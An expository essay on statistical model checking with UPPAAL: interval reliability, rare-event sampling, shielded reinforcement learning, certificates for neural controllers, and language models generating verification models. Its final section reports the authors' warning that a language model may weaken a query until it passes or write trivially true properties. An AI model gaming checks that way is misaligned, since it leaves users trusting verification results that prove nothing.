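Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities. UPPAAL SMC can estimate the average, across runs, of the highest or lowest value a quantity reaches in each run, such as the largest number of trains stopped at once in the first 20 time units. The tutorial reports an estimate of 3.648 ± 0.013 for this example from 20,000 runs. The tool bases this margin on Student's t-distribution, which is reliable when the values are roughly bell-shaped or the runs are very numerous. Budde and colleagues show how a closely related method, the normal interval, can fail. In their example, a cost of 1,000 occurs with probability 1/1,000 and the cost is otherwise zero, so the true average is 1. With 500 runs, a nominal 95% interval contained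 the true average only about 39% of the time, because the expensive outcome never occurred in the other 61% of cases.

The Student's t method does better on more ordinary models. On 44 benchmark problems with 1,000 runs each, its coverage averaged 94.7% and was 90.2% in the worst case. This shortfall is small for a typical engineering question, but safety analysis is concerned with events like the expensive outcome in the first example.

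### Rare failures

Even a sound interval may be useless if the failure is rare enough. *Importance Sampling for Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jegourel, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a single component that waits a random time between 0 and 1,000,000 and then moves to A or B. The edge to A is open only during the last time unit, and the component then picks it half the time, so the probability of reaching A is 1 in 2 million.

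At the default settings, almost certainly no run would reach A, and the tool would report a probability between 0 and about 0.05. This is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 2 million from 1 in 100. A useful estimate here needs a small error relative to the probability itself. The typical relative error is about 1/√(pN), where p is the probability and N is the number of runs, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p runs. For this component, that is 200 million runs, or more than two days at a thousand runs per second.

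Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Jegourel and colleagues first use UPPAAL's exhaustive zone analysis to find dead ends, states from which the failure is no longer reachable. The simulator then avoids them and gives each run a weight equal to its original likelihood divided by its new one. In the example, every run now waits until the last time unit and moves to A, with a weight of 1/1,000,000 × 1/2, so a single run gives the exact answer.

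They prove that this never makes the estimate more variable than plain simulation. However, the exhaustive analysis brings back the state explosion that simulation was meant to avoid. Avoiding dead ends also helps less when a failure requires a long series of unlikely events.

Importance splitting suits such cases better. As Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards explain, it breaks the path to the failure into levels, estimates the probability of getting from each level to the next, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the failure. If there are three levels, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being reached from the one before, the failure has a probability of 1 in a million. The program can estimate each of these probabilities from a few thousand runs by restarting from states that reached the previous level.

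In *Importance Splitting in Uppaal* (2022), Larsen, Legay and colleagues investigated how to build importance splitting into UPPAAL SMC. They acknowledged that the basic method cannot reliably estimate the probabilities of rare events, because its simulations exercise only a model's most likely behaviour.

Splitting needs a score for how close a state is to failure, and a poor score wastes the effort. One natural score, the number of components that have already failed, misses failures that depend on timing. In the component above, only the clock changes until the component moves to A. Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) address this by searching backwards from the failure and using the upper and lower limits on each running timer to judge which states are close to failure. Their prototype works on input/output stochastic automata, a related kind of model.

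## 2015 to 2026: measuring learned controllers

UPPAAL SMC measures how well an existing controller performs. In 2015, David, Jensen and colleagues, in *Uppaal Stratego*, added a way to produce the controller as well. Their tool computes a strategy, a rule that tells the controller which action to take in each state. The work has four steps:

1. The tool ignores the model's probabilities and costs. This leaves a game against an environment that may pick any delay or event the model allows, however unlikely.
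2. An older branch of UPPAAL, called Tiga, solves the game. It finds a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the environment does. Where several actions are safe, the strategy permits all of them.
3. The tool restores the probabilities and costs and simulates the system under this strategy. It then uses reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that turn out well, to pick one cheap action per state from those permitted.
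4. The user fixes the learned strategy and measures it with SMC.

Step 1 can ignore the probabilities because safety depends only on which events are possible, as *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) explains. Its example is a car that must follow another as closely as it can without crashing. A safe strategy has to allow for the car in front braking hard, even if it rarely does. How often it brakes affects only the average distance between the cars, which is the quantity to be minimized.

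Steps 3 and 4 both use simulated runs, but only step 4 yields a confidence interval. During training, the strategy keeps changing, and the program favours choices that have done well so far, partly by luck. The average cost in training is therefore an unreliable estimate of the final strategy's cost. Once the user has fixed the strategy, it determines every choice the controller makes, so new runs are independent samples of a single random process.

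### The bouncing ball, query by query

Tiga solves games on timed automata but cannot handle most hybrid systems. For these, *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) replaces step 2 with an approximation built from simulations. The result is a shield, a rule that allows a controller only the actions judged safe in the current state.

The paper's main example is a bouncing ball that loses a random amount of speed on each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds a player decides whether to hit it, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each attempt adds 1 to a cost counter. If the ball becomes too slow, it enters a location called Stop and the player has failed. The paper runs twelve queries on this model.

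The first query learns a strategy that minimises the cost over 120 seconds and takes no account of safety. The cheapest option is never to hit the ball, and the program learned to do exactly that. The second query plots a run, and the third estimates the average cost from 100 runs as roughly 0. The fourth measures safety:

`Pr[<=120;10000](<> Ball.Stop) under efficient`

All 10,000 runs reached Stop, so the tool put the probability of failure between 0.9995 and 1, with 99% confidence.

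The fifth query builds the shield. It divides the ball's possible speeds and heights into a grid of 1,300 by 550 cells for each of the ball's two locations, 1.43 million cells in total. From nine evenly spaced points in each cell, the program simulates each action until the player's next decision and records which cells the ball reaches. It then deletes every cell in which the ball has stopped. After that, it deletes any cell where every available action can lead to a deleted cell, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to delete. The shield permits an action only if none of its recorded outcomes is a deleted cell.

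Building the shield took 218 seconds. The sixth query saves the shield. A separate program then merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into 2,972 regions, and the seventh query loads this compressed version. The eighth query plots a run in which the player chooses at random among the permitted actions. The ball stays in the air, but the player hits it more often than necessary.

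The ninth query learns a strategy that uses few hits while staying within the shield, and the tenth plots a run of it. The eleventh estimates that the strategy uses 34.6 ± 0.6 hits per 120 seconds. The last query repeats the safety measurement. None of the 10,000 runs failed, and the tool put the probability of failure between 0 and 0.00053.

### What 10,000 runs without a failure establish

By the Clopper–Pearson method, the upper limit is the failure probability p at which 10,000 successes in a row would have a chance of 0.005, half of the 1% error rate:

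p = 1 − 0.005^(1/10000) ≈ 0.00053

The query fixes the number of runs in advance, so early stopping cannot distort this limit.

The result supports a claim that the strategy is at least 99.947% safe. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields for this and three other models with 10,000 runs each, again without a failure. The caption of their results table gives the figure as 99.47%, which looks like a dropped digit and makes the possible failure rate ten times too high.

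Whether 0.00053 is small enough depends on how long the system will operate. A day contains 720 periods of 120 seconds. If each period had an independent 0.00053 probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a day would be 1 − (1 − 0.00053)^720, or about 32%. The true chance may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 runs cannot show that. After N runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability per run is about 5.3/N, so it would take roughly 380,000 failure-free runs to lower the daily figure to 1%.

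Even this calculation treats a day as 720 separate runs, each starting afresh. Every run ends after 120 seconds, so none provides evidence about a ball that has been in play for an hour.

### Testing the shields themselves

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for building shields in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. They had first tried the usual alternative, penalising failure during training. When a dead ball was penalised as heavily as 1,000 hits, the program learned a strategy that averaged about 48 hits per 120 seconds and was still unsafe.

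A shield would be provably safe if the program found every cell that each action can lead to. In practice, it finds only the cells its sample points reach. A point between two samples may lead to a different cell, and the shield may then permit an action it should block.

Brorholt and colleagues tested eight shields for the bouncing ball, with a million runs each. The player chose actions at random, and the shield corrected the unsafe ones. They did not use a trained player because it might have learned to act safely most of the time, and the shield would then seldom have had to correct it. Seven of the shields had no unsafe runs. The eighth, which combined the coarser of two grids with only two sample points per dimension, let an unsafe run through.

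A random player is a good test of a shield, but it doesn't replace measuring the final strategy. A program that learns to use fewer hits could settle into the states where the shield wrongly lets the player wait, which a random player might rarely reach.

By the same formula, a million runs without a failure support a safety probability of at least 99.9995%. The 2023 paper gives this figure for its other models, but for the bouncing ball it gives 99.9999%, which would take about 5.3 million runs without a failure.

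The team also built a shield with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set of states guaranteed to include every possible outcome. That shield is proven safe for every run of the model, but it took 41 hours to compute. On the same grid, the sampling method took 19 minutes with four points per dimension and produced largely the same shield, but without that proof.

A result for a voltage converter shows why the difference matters. On the coarsest grid, two sample points per dimension produced a shield that passed its statistical test. With three or four points, the program found more possible outcomes and calculated that even the starting state could not be kept safe on this grid. The first shield existed only because the program had missed some outcomes, and the test did not detect the omissions. They may have been harmless, since a coarse grid exaggerates the danger, but the test alone could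 not establish that.

The study also compared shielding a controller during training with adding the shield afterwards. In the car-following problem, where the penalty rises with the distance to the car in front, the controller trained under the shield had a penalty of 6,912, and the one shielded only after training had a penalty of 11,371. The second controller had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked, and it had not learned to act well in the situations that followed. When the team chose replacement actions to minimise the penalty, it fell only to 10,768.

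### When the model differs from the world

All these figures describe a model. In the 2023 version, the ball starts between 7 and 10 metres up and loses between 3% and 15% of its speed on each bounce. A ball that lost 20% would be outside the model, so neither a million simulated runs nor the 41-hour proof would cover it.

The same gap exists in practical applications. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, used Stratego to control the outlet of a pond near Aarhus that collects rainwater from nearby streets. In simulation, the learned strategies prevented emergency overflows, which the existing fixed outlet did not always do. The model leaves out evaporation, seepage and rain falling directly on the pond, which earlier work had found negligible. It also treats the outflow at each valve setting as constant,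 although it actually depends on the water level. The weather is harder to model. In a small example in the paper, rain lasts between 8 and 12 time units, and a controller that is safe in every such shower could fail in one that lasts 13.

One response is to learn part of the model from data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the program knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. It counts them during training, computes an interval for each probability, and updates the shield as the intervals narrow. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the user accepts at most 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action. This may prevent the program from ever collecting the data that would show the action is safe enough. An optimistic shield permits the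 action, but the true risk may be 30%. Neither shield can account for an event that the modeller left out.

Shields that allow some risk also have a limitation that better data cannot remove. A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to failure, however improbable, without restricting any safe strategy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can do the equivalent for a limit on the probability of failure. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss sends the system to one of two states, each with an action that always leads to failure. A strategy that takes this action in only one state fails half the time, which is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always fails. The shield's decision is based only on the path the system actually took, so it cannot distinguish between these strategies and must either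 restrict an acceptable one or allow an unacceptable one.

### Certificates for neural networks

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, apply statistical model checking to neural networks that control simulated robots. Their program, which does not use UPPAAL, makes many small random changes to a network, simulates each version, and adjusts the network toward the versions that performed best. It then tests the result on new random scenarios. If the network fails any of them, the program adds those scenarios to the training set and starts again. A network that passes receives a certificate stating, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios would lead to a safety violation or a score below a stated minimum.

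At these settings, a single test needs 459 runs without a failure, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. But the loop may test many networks, and each additional test is another chance for a bad network to pass by luck. If ten networks each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 10%. Curcio and colleagues say that their certificates required well over 1,000 consecutive successes. A network that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.00004 probability of succeeding 1,000 times in a row, so repeated testing is not a serious problem here.

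They evaluated the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Humanoid, its hardest walking task, the certified minimum score was 12,240, while the best average among the rival methods they list was 11,888. In the Ant task, a rival averaged 10,133, above the certified minimum of 6,505. They also checked 25 publicly available networks from other projects for safety alone, and 19 failed, each with at least one simulated scenario that ended in an unsafe state such as a fall.

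Producing the certificates takes a lot of computing. The Humanoid network took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours of computing on one, whereas the rival methods needed between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics card. Curcio and colleagues write that the Humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate allows for failure in up to 1% of scenarios. With 1% random noise in the sensors and motors, the certified minimum fell to 10,978. The team has not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

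### Language models that write the model

Having a language model write the UPPAAL model adds another possible source of error. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) connected language models to UPPAAL's editor and verifier. The user describes a system in ordinary language, the language model writes the automata and queries, and UPPAAL checks them. The team tried this in seven case studies with Claude, a language model from Anthropic.

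In one case, Claude found and fixed two bugs in a model of cars changing lanes, which the team had repeatedly failed to repair. In another, it worked out that a conveyor belt sorted boxes wrongly because a second black box reset the only timer before the machine had ejected the first. That session took 17 minutes.

UPPAAL also revealed an error in Claude's analysis of network schedules. Claude predicted that a message would miss its deadline with probability 1/64, or about 0.016, but SMC estimated the probability at between 0.027 and 0.038. The exhaustive engine then checked the combinations of clock errors and found that two failed, rather than the one Claude had expected, so the probability was 2/64, or about 0.031. Comparing the two engines also exposed three defects in the statistical version of the model that Claude had written. In one of them, a guard requiring an exact value biased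 a random choice.

UPPAAi does not check that a generated model is the intended one. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model can build the wrong abstraction, write a property that is true for trivial reasons, or weaken a query until it passes. They recommend a partial safeguard, which is to break the model on purpose and trust a property only if it then fails. This test catches trivially true properties, but it cannot detect a correct analysis of the wrong system. The user can inspect and edit every change, and they leave it to an expert in the field to judge whether the model matches reality. Each case was a single session, and Dolog and colleagues describe their conclusions as judgements rather than measurements.

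Their own storm-water pond example shows that such a judgement has to cover the water level and the rain scenarios as well as the overflow rate. Claude built the model from scratch and used Stratego to learn a controller that should prevent overflows while keeping the water level high. In the final version, the learned controller overflowed in 5.5% ± 3.9% of simulated days. Random valve settings did about as well, with at most 5%, but only because they left the pond nearly empty, at an average of 0.22 metres compared with 1.32 under the learned controller. Claude pointed out that its invented rain scenarios were stress tests, with 34 to 108 millimetres a day compared with an average of about 2 in Denmark.
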